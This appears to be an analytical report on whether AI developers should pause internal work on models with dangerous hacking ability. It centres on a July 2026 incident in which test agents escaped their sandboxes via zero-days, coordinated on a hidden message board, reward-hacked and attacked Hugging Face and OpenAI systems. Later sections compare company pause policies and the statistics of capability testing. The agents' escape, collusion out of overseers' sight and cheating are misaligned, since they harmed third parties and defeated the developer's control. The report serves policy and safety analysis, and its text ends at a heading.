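# Pausing AI development work that lacks the security and monitoring required by a model's cyber capability

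## Why a model can do harm before it is released

AI developers train, test and use a model inside the company long before they offer it to customers. Some now set conditions on this earlier period as well as on the launch. Once a model becomes good enough at breaking into computer systems, they must stop any work on it that lacks security controls of a stated strength. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, applied such a rule in August 2026 to Astra, a model it had not yet released. Such a rule makes sense only if a model can do damage while its developer is still the only one who has it, as happened in July 2026.

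A model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model to get output, which is called inference. Much of the later training consists of reinforcement learning (RL) runs, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Before answering or acting, current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, which developers can read and search. In agentic use, the model also uses tools to run code, install software and open web pages. Developers usually confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that limits what its code can reach. In internal deployment, the developer's own staff use the model for real work, whether or not it is later released.

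### The incident of July 2026

In early July, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. To find the upper limit of the models' ability, OpenAI ran them without the classifiers that block dangerous requests in its products. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, only a link to an internal service from which agents could install software packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got out through zero-days in that service, which are flaws that its maintainers did not know about. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers.

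METR, which evaluates AI models independently of the companies that build them, sent two staff members to OpenAI's offices, along with a third investigator from the research group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

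Hugging Face recovered a log of more than 17,000 actions. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the company later reconstructed the intrusion and found that the agents had spent about two and a half days inside its systems and accessed five datasets of customer content. OpenAI found that agents had run code on 41 production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

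Hugging Face noticed the incident first. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and, for 16 July, from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | Saw an agent use a message board and reach the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | OpenAI's security responders | Traced an alert to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
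| 5–7 July | OpenAI's security responders | Found an administrator-level compromise of the package service, took it offline and blocked the known routes; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Disclosed an intrusion by an autonomous agent system, without knowing which model lay behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data |
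| 19 July | OpenAI's security responders | Received an alert about unusual use of credentials and began stopping ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Both companies | Found that they were tracing the same stolen credentials |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Made its part in the incident public |

The alert at OpenAI came six days after the Hugging Face intrusion ended. It concerned the agents' activity in OpenAI's own network, where they gained administrator control of a research cluster that same day. OpenAI learned of the connection to the intrusion only by comparing information with Hugging Face.

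The two investigations agree on much of the cause. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and some of those may have no solution. These 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents stuck on them rarely gave up, and instead looked for ways to cheat. This is usually called reward hacking, which means getting the score in a way the task's designer did not intend. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the prototype, and that training had then reinforced this behavior, which may have carried over into the July tests.

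OpenAI and METR differ on what the agents were after at Hugging Face. In its first statement, of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described an effort to obtain the test solutions. METR concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of opening the message board, agents had worked out how to generate a valid flag for any task, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved any score. By late August OpenAI had moved partly towards METR's view. It still named the search for solutions as a primary driver, but added that many agents kept attacking when they already held the right flag. METR based its conclusion on about 1,300 transcripts, though the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they described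 as often unreliable. If METR is right, better protection of the answers would not have removed the reason for the attack.

The rest of the cause was that OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards of its commercial products or the monitors that read the chain of thought in many of its training runs. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system as of late August would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but by then OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident. METR could not test the claim because its agreement with OpenAI did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards.

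Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the technical report as a record of warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then sued the company on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in an exploitable environment. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times, though the company had disclosed only 27 instances. IBTimes UK cautions that this does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem every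 major laboratory has identified.

The dates support at least part of the charge. Agents had already exploited one unknown flaw in the package service in late June, so a second one in July was a realistic possibility. OpenAI has conceded that some early signals should have led to a faster response, but it disputes that the failure was unique to OpenAI.

### Theft, misuse and unauthorised action

An unreleased model can cause harm in more ways than the one seen in July, and the defences differ.

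Somebody may steal the weights. A thief with a copy can run the model on other hardware without the developer's filters, and the developer cannot recall it. This risk begins as soon as training produces a capable version, regardless of launch plans. The defence is to encrypt the weights, restrict where they are stored and limit which people and machines have access. OpenAI did some of this for the July prototype after the fact. It moved the weights into restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

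An employee, a contractor or an intruder using either's account may also misuse the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) names malicious users as one of two pathways to severe cyber harm and says that safeguards must cover both during development as well as before deployment. But most of the measures it lists against malicious users are for customers, such as refusals, classifiers and tighter limits on accounts that look risky. Staff may work with versions of the model that lack these measures, as in the ExploitGym runs. A developer can vet a few dozen researchers far better than it can vet the public, which makes this sort of misuse less likely, but a malicious researcher could have a much less restricted model than a customer would.

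OpenAI's other pathway is unauthorised action by the model itself, as in the July incident. The agents were running on OpenAI's computers, in a test that OpenAI had launched. Encrypting the weights or vetting staff would have made no difference, because nobody had stolen anything to start the incident or asked for an attack from inside OpenAI. The relevant safeguards are isolation, so that an agent cannot reach other systems, and monitoring, so that a person or a program can step in when it tries.

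Other developers have had the same problem. Meta disclosed in August that a model under development had hacked a third party's system after an outside testing company misconfigured the model's internet access, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Anthropic's Mythos 5, under test at the UK AI Security Institute, created fake identities to press a software maintainer into approving malware, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, The Decoder reported. OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity after July and by late October had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity tied to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training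 after security overhaul* (2026). These cases vary considerably in severity, and some were little more than failed attempts or nuisances, but together they suggest that the July incident was not a freak event.

An agent that breaks out for a trivial reason may also leave behind access that a person could use to steal a model's weights. In OpenAI's network, the agents obtained tokens for the service that stores the company's cloud secrets, which is the sort of access a weight thief would want.

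### Development gates and release gates

A release gate allows a developer to offer a model to outside users only if stated safeguards are in place. A development gate applies the same kind of condition to training, testing and internal use. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for measuring dangerous capabilities and setting the protections they require, contains both. A model at the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one at the higher Critical threshold also needs them during development.

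No release gate could have prevented the July incident by itself. The prototype behind most of the activity was never going to be released, so it would never have faced a release decision. GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial model, but its commercial safeguards were largely additions around the model (classifiers, a system prompt, automatic review of actions), and the copies under test ran without them. OpenAI later found that the production ChatGPT set-up and system prompt could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

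A developer needs to know what a model can do without safeguards in order to decide how strong the product's safeguards have to be. If OpenAI had left the safeguards on, the test would have measured the product rather than the model. A release gate therefore creates a demand for the kind of test that went wrong. If a developer tightens the gate and does nothing else, it will probably run more tests of dangerous capability, with the same risk each time. A development gate has to rely on protections that leave the model's ability intact, so it can use isolation and monitoring but not refusals.

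A development gate is also inadequate if it starts at too high a capability level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the company had placed GPT-5.6 Sol at High, not Critical, so the framework's condition on development work did not apply to that model in July. Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but a different research model from the same family regained administrator access to OpenAI's package service on 19 July, using material that earlier agents had left behind.

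On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that, based on its latest evaluations of Astra and expert assessments, it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capability. It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its strengthened security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, and better protection of the weights. It also put all agentic uses of the model, including training and evaluation, under monitoring that checks the chain of thought and can trigger a security response to interrupt high-risk activity.

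## Which capability level should stop which work

In its August decision, OpenAI applied a rule it had written well before any of its models came close to this level of hacking ability. Such a rule describes an ability, specifies the work that must stop or change once a model has it, and gives someone the power to decide. OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework as a beta on 18 December 2023. The thresholds it applied to Astra come from the 15 April 2025 revision, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

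### High and Critical in OpenAI's framework

The framework covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that speeds up AI research. It concerns only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases existing risks of such harm, and the Critical level if it creates a new kind of threat.

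In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks today. It might automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, meaning systems with decent defences, or automate the search for useful flaws and their exploitation. To reach Critical, a model has to pass either of two harder tests:

- With the help of tools, it can find zero-days and write working exploits for them, at all severity levels, in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human intervention.
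- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise novel strategies for attacking hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish.

The zero-day test requires exploits across many systems, so a single exploit would not satisfy it, however spectacular. A model could satisfy the strategy test using far fewer flaws if it devised and carried out a new kind of attack. OpenAI doesn't define "many" or "hardened" numerically, so deciding which level a model has reached takes judgement as well as test scores.

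At the High level of cyber capability, OpenAI must have security controls in place while it develops the model. It needs safeguards against misuse before it offers the model to outside users, and safeguards against misalignment (harm the model causes on its own initiative) before large-scale internal deployment. Cybersecurity is the only one of the three areas where reaching High triggers the requirement for internal deployment. OpenAI's reason is that a model able to get past sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk.

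The High level therefore applies to more than release, and the framework put some conditions on GPT-5.6 Sol inside the company before July. But OpenAI does not define "large-scale internal deployment", so it is unclear whether the term covers a hacking test with about 1,200 agents.

At the Critical level, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In 2025 it had not yet worked out those safeguards, and its appendix lists security controls only for High. OpenAI therefore committed to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". The commitments for the other two areas use nearly the same wording.

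Read literally, the halt ends once OpenAI has written the standards down, while the duty to have sufficient safeguards comes from a different part of the framework. OpenAI also leaves "further development" undefined, so an employee could not tell from the text whether the halt covers a safety experiment on a finished model or a test of whether the model is at Critical.

In August, OpenAI paused only the Astra activities that fell short of its new security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had defined these requirements in the weeks after the Hugging Face incident and had begun to put them in place. Some Astra training and evaluation already complied, but a significant number of workloads were still on hold.

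If those requirements amount to a Critical standard, OpenAI had specified one and could let compliant work continue, but it did not claim in either post that they do. OpenAI could also argue that the halt never applied, because on 7 August it had only failed to rule out Critical. The framework weakens that argument, since it calls for additional safeguards during development even for models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it was still rewriting the document on 18 August. The partial pause is defensible under the 2025 text only on a fairly generous reading.

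Since then, OpenAI has moved towards conditions that apply even before a model reaches a capability threshold. In a 28 September post, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. Such rules would cover a model that causes trouble below Critical, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in July.

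### Who recommends, who decides and who oversees

The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, makes the recommendations. It receives one report on the model's capabilities and another on the safeguards. It can find that the model has crossed a threshold, ask for deeper testing, or conclude that the safeguards are too weak and propose better ones. OpenAI instructs the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk, which favours a partial pause over a full one.

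OpenAI Leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or their designee, makes the decision. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms, and may decide without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. It can demand reports and review decisions, which the board can reverse if necessary.

The advisers are therefore chosen by the person they advise, who answers only to the board. This is a bigger weakness in a development gate than in a release gate, because outsiders can see a launch and ask whether the company followed its rules, but they cannot see a training run that should have stopped. The arrangement does let the company act quickly. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the evening of 6 August and announced the pause the next day.

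### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind write the rule

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, initially promised to pause but later withdrew the promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the first version of the policy, from September 2023, as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up.

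Anthropic (2026) announced a third version of the policy on 24 February 2026, which dropped the pledge. The company cited a collective action problem, arguing that total risk depends on what all developers do, so a pause by one might give the lead to those with the weakest protections. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes an initial reaction that was "rather negative", but stresses that Anthropic did not lower any existing protection.

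Others disputed whether there had ever been a firm promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a critic recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that Anthropic had basically given up on hard commitments, but credited it with admitting this openly rather than breaking its word later.

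Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, sets four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage, and the automation of research. It sets none for cybersecurity, so a Claude model could meet both of OpenAI's criteria for Critical cyber capability without crossing any threshold in Anthropic's policy on the basis of that capability alone.

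Anthropic still commits to delaying development in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk assessments and any resulting plans. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the assessment.

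Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), released on 17 April 2026, tracks hacking ability. According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the framework uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further mitigation. Each level has a mitigation approach and recommended security. The framework classes cyber risk as misuse, separately from misalignment.

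According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, no model can be broadly deployed until an internal governance body has approved a safety case, a documented argument that the risk is acceptable. By this account, the central rule governs when a model can be released. Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies safety and security mitigations before a model reaches a critical level, as part of normal development.

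| Policy | Trigger in or nearest to cyber | Work affected | Consequence | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automated attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automated discovery and use of relevant flaws | Development, large-scale internal use, release | Security controls from development onwards; further safeguards before large-scale internal use and release | Can lower safeguards if a rival lacks comparable ones, under strict conditions |
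| OpenAI, Critical | Zero-day exploits across many hardened systems, or novel end-to-end attacks | All further development | Halt until standards exist; sufficient safeguards during development | Same as for High |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No cyber threshold; delay rules start at automated AI research | Development and deployment | Delay until there is a strong case that the risk is contained, or until safeguards match those of competitors | Applies only with a clear lead, or if all relevant competitors are demonstrably safe |
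| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Critical Capability Level for cyber | Broad deployment | An internal body must first approve a safety case | Security levels are recommendations |

Frontier AI safety policies share a commitment to halt development if worrying capabilities emerge before the mitigations are ready, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies differ mainly in how much work has to stop, when the developer decides on the safeguards, and whether competitors' conduct matters.

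### Halting everything or only the work that falls short

A full halt is easy to understand and hard to evade, because nobody has to classify hundreds of computing jobs and no team can argue that its own job is the safe one. It also gives the company a strong reason to prepare, since late safeguards would stop all the work. The July incident supports a full halt, because a targeted stop protects only against weaknesses that somebody has already found. OpenAI had blocked the escape routes it knew about before cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and four days later agents were attacking Hugging Face.

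But a full halt also stops the work that would make the model safer. Researchers need to run a model to test monitors on it, study why it misbehaves and find out what it can do. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment workloads into the new environments first, which a complete stop would have ruled out. Existing weights can also still be stolen after training stops. And the more work a finding of Critical would stop, the more reluctant a company will be to make one. OpenAI acted on evidence that was still preliminary, and it may have found that easier because compliant work could continue.

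A partial halt can still put real pressure on researchers to fix their own team's environment, because the halted work can't resume until the environment meets the requirements. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, described the time needed to meet them as "how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

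The partial halt seems the better rule, provided that all the work stops first and each job restarts only after someone who isn't waiting for its results has checked it. After the July incident, OpenAI did something close to this for models running in its research clusters. It paused every run that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then went through the workloads one by one.

### Settling the safeguards early or late

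OpenAI wrote its High controls into the 2025 framework and left the Critical controls for later. This left the company defining stronger requirements in August, when it already had a model that might need them and delays to its research were mounting. People in that position will be tempted to choose a standard they can meet soon. If OpenAI had published the standard a year earlier, outsiders could have compared the company's actions with it.

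Anthropic has argued from experience against fixing such lists. Earlier versions of its policy named specific controls for future capability levels, which it now considers "overly rigid". It prefers to describe the argument a developer must be able to make and the kinds of attacker that argument must address. When it loosened its testing rules in 2024, it similarly said that tests chosen in advance can miss new risks or turn out too cautious. For example, few people drafting a security standard in 2025 would have anticipated that supposedly separate agents would improvise a shared message board.

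OpenAI's 2025 framework named much of what was missing in July. Its examples of safeguards against a misaligned model include sandboxing, limits on internet access and credentials, and a second AI that supervises an agent's actions. But the framework did not make these examples a checklist, and OpenAI ran the July tests without such monitoring. A more detailed list would have helped only if staff had been required to apply it to tests as well as products.

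A developer should be able to fix its aim early and leave the methods open. It could commit now to ensuring that no single failure will let an agent reach the internet, and choose the technology later. OpenAI's August requirements for network isolation take roughly this form. If a developer has not settled its safeguards in time, the halt clause requires it to stop.

But the halt is only as strong as the standard for ending it. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the framework's sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so it "isn't much of a commitment". That criticism is fair. "Sufficiently minimize" could mean a one-in-ten chance of disaster or one in a million, and a company can end a halt by writing down a weak standard.

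### Making the rule depend on competitors

If a careful developer stops for a year and a careless one does not, the careless one ends up with the most capable models and sets the pace for everyone. The careful one loses influence and the advanced models it needs for safety research. Anthropic fears that an unconditional promise to pause would lead to this outcome. It acknowledges that the situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

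The argument works better for release than for development. If a rival already sells a model with the same hacking skill, holding back another one prevents little misuse. But an agent that breaks out of a company's own test harms whoever it attacks, whatever competitors are doing. The harm to Hugging Face in July would have been just as great if every other laboratory had been equally careless. The argument applies partly to theft, since stolen weights matter less once anyone can download a comparable model. Competition does affect how much a company loses by waiting, but the loss also depends on the length of the wait. A company would lose much less by spending a few weeks rebuilding sandboxes than by accepting the open-ended pause in Anthropic's argument.

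Anthropic's conditions are also hard to meet. It will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can show that they have contained the risk. If Anthropic and two rivals are running close together and one rival has poor safeguards, neither condition is met and Anthropic has no obligation to delay. Yet the pressure to cut corners is greatest in this kind of race. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not commit to doing so.

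OpenAI's framework also takes competitors into account, but its requirements stand unless OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. Even then, OpenAI may relax its requirements only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, it announces the change, and it remains more protective than the other developer. When the facts about competitors are unclear, as they usually are, OpenAI's safeguards stay in place, whereas Anthropic's duty to delay does not take effect. OpenAI's default is sounder for a development gate because uncertainty about rivals does not reduce the danger an escaped agent poses to people.

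Each company has already slowed down on its own. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work. The pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks to pre-training, the first stage of building its next models. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company wanted to improve the protection of its weights and its alignment standards first, and that no incident had forced the decision. Anthropic's newly listed shares were up 8% at the time, so investors did not obviously punish the delay, though share prices move for many reasons.

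These cases weaken the claim that pausing alone does a company too much harm, at least when the pause lasts several weeks. They are weaker evidence about a year-long pause, which neither company seems keen to try. Anthropic's October roadmap includes a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have called for common standards requiring every developer to show that it has sufficient safeguards before its models pass each new capability threshold. They argue that cautious companies would then not lose ground, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They did not specify how anyone would enforce the thresholds or what part governments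 might play.

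## Deciding whether a model has reached the level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It based this on expert assessments and only a few days of internal evaluations, and gave no scores. On 1 September, 25 days later, it said it now believed Astra met the threshold. Its wording follows the zero-day criterion in its framework rather than the alternative about novel attack strategies.

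### The evidence on Astra

OpenAI's most striking number came from a public test, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), which uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, and has to build an exploit. Automatic checks give credit for 16 abilities, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. In May, the models then on public sale could routinely reach the faulty code and cause a crash, but almost never achieved that last step. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not on public sale, achieved it for 18 of the 41 flaws.

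Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI gave the model five attempts at each flaw and awarded full marks if any attempt ran arbitrary code. The score therefore means that Astra succeeded at least once in five attempts on every flaw, which is a lower bar than succeeding every time.

Memory may also have raised the score. The flaws and their fixes were already public, so Astra could have learned about them in training, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw in the same engine and exploited that one instead.

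OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 high-severity V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra's success rate was 39.0%. The drop from 100% does not measure contamination, because success on the newer set means running arbitrary code, which some of its flaws may not allow. While working on this set, Astra also found two zero-days that the task description had not pointed to, and used them in an exploit. This is more direct evidence for the Critical criterion than the score.

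GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on the newer flaws, but the benchmark's limit of 300 turns held it back, according to a footnote in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. A turn is one round of reasoning and one tool call. With fewer limits, Sol scored 11.5%, which cuts Astra's lead from about sevenfold to a little over threefold.

| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known browser-engine flaws | 100% | 78.5% |
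| Newer-flaw set | Exploit 20 flaws disclosed June–August 2026 | 39.0% | 5.5% (11.5% with fewer limits) |
| ExploitGym, revised version | Turn 869 known flaws into working exploits | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how compiled programs function without their source code, in one attempt | 88.0% | 55.9% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break components inspired by those in OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
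| FrontierCyber, run by the security company Irregular | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |

Sandbox Bench matters most for a development gate because its targets resemble software that OpenAI uses around its own agents. All but one of the flaws it includes were zero-days. OpenAI says it does not rely on this software alone for security, because further layers of containment surround it.

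Most of the other benchmarks start from a known flaw, so they cannot show that a model can find new ones. OpenAI relied mainly on tests led by its own experts to assess this. The experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, then supervised it for safety without offering ideas or steering its research. Astra could use the web and up to 64 subagents, which are copies of it that work on parts of the task.

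Astra produced a working attack against a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that their build lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. The adapted exploit escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. Astra also needed less than 12 hours to find new flaws in a hardened operating system and turn one into an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control.

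In Irregular's tests, Astra found zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category. These results may still be compatible with those of OpenAI's experts, who let Astra work for a day or more with many subagents and may have meant something different by "hardened".

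The evidence that Astra could break some hardened systems unaided is strong. The threshold requires "many", and the evidence for that is thinner because OpenAI describes only a browser and an operating system in any detail. OpenAI's decision to rate Astra Critical was reasonable and leaned towards caution. Later work strengthens the case for it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that a version of Astra with extra security training found 81 unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, a browser that developers had already hardened with several generations of AI models. OpenAI also rates that version Critical.

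### Acting before the result is confirmed

A developer that waits for a confirmed result assumes its model is below the threshold until tests show otherwise, while one that acts on "cannot rule out" assumes the model has reached it. If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, Astra work that fell short of the new security requirements could have continued for the 25 days from 7 August to 1 September, and OpenAI would then have learned that it had been running a Critical model under inadequate controls.

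The tests that determine whether a model has reached the level are among the most dangerous things a developer does with it. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack real software for more than a day at a stretch, with web access. The July incident began during a much more routine test of hacking ability. If a developer strengthens its isolation only after such tests confirm the danger, it will have run them under the old protections.

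Waiting for confirmation also rewards poor testing. If a developer runs a few weak tests and finds nothing, it can carry on as before. Under the cautious rule, the developer could rule out very little with those tests, so it would have to restrict the work or test properly.

But if the suspicion turns out to be wrong, a pause wastes weeks of researchers' time, leaves expensive computers idle and delays the product. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* noted that the pause could delay the release. It also quoted Michael Dalton of OpenAI's technical staff, who had said earlier that week that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Caution can also hinder people who defend computer systems. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would block some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's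 most powerful cyber tools*.

A developer that wrongly concludes that its model is safe risks a theft or an escape that it may be unable to undo. Suppose, for illustration, that a pause costs $200 million and would prevent a disaster costing $200 billion, which is severe harm under OpenAI's framework. The pause is then worth its cost if the chance of that disaster without it exceeds one in a thousand. Nobody can measure such a chance precisely, but a developer can have good reason to pause even if it thinks a disaster is unlikely. The developer also has a conflict of interest, because it pays for the pause while most of the damage from an attack falls on others. A developer looking after its own finances will therefore demand more evidence than the public would want.

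Under the cautious rule, a developer could end up restricting every capable model indefinitely, because no amount of testing completely rules out an ability. The developer therefore has to decide how small a chance that a model has the ability it will accept.

### How many failures are enough

Suppose an agent tries a difficult attack 20 times and fails every time. If each attempt is independent and has the same chance p of success, the probability of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)^20. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

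(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

The true success rate could therefore be as high as about 14%, because an agent with a rate just below that would still fail all 20 attempts in slightly more than one test out of 20. To lower the bound to 1%, the developer needs 299 failures in a row, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. As a rule of thumb, the bound after n failures in a row is about 3/n.

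Even a 1% success rate may be too high. An agent with that rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and OpenAI had about 1,200 agents running in July.

The same arithmetic applies to Irregular's hardest category, where Astra failed all seven challenges. If those seven were a random sample of similar challenges, the result would still be consistent with Astra being able to solve about 35% of such challenges. The result is a reason to doubt that Astra can break fully hardened targets, but seven challenges were too few to rule that out.

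Three hundred attempts need not be expensive. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the released version of Astra on a difficult simulated network, the median successful run cost $429. At that price, 300 runs would cost about $130,000, although failed runs might cost more. A bigger problem is that real attempts are not independent, because they share a model, a set of tools, a time limit and often a target. If the target contains no flaw that the model can reach, every attempt will fail, and the later failures provide no new information. If the tools are badly configured, every attempt will fail for a reason unrelated to the model's ability. Agents may also help one another, as they did through their message board in July.

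Suppose a developer makes 15 attempts on each of 20 targets, for 300 in all. If attempts on the same target have a correlation of r, a standard approximation is that the 300 are worth about 300 / (1 + 14r) independent attempts. If r is 0.5, that is about 38 attempts, which gives a bound of roughly 8%. If attempts on the same target always succeed or fail together, r is 1, and the developer has only 20 independent attempts and a bound of 14%. Adding targets therefore helps more than repeating attempts on the same ones.

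AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* resamples whole tasks as well as individual runs to estimate uncertainty for its shorter cyber tasks. AISI has also published optstop, a tool that continues testing where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough. Neither method can correct an error that affects every task in the same way.

Showing that a model has an ability takes far fewer attempts than showing that it lacks one. One verified exploit is enough to show that a model can produce it, so a handful of expert-led tests could support the finding that Astra was Critical. Showing that Astra was below Critical would have taken hundreds of varied attempts that all failed.

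### Results from the UK institute's network ranges

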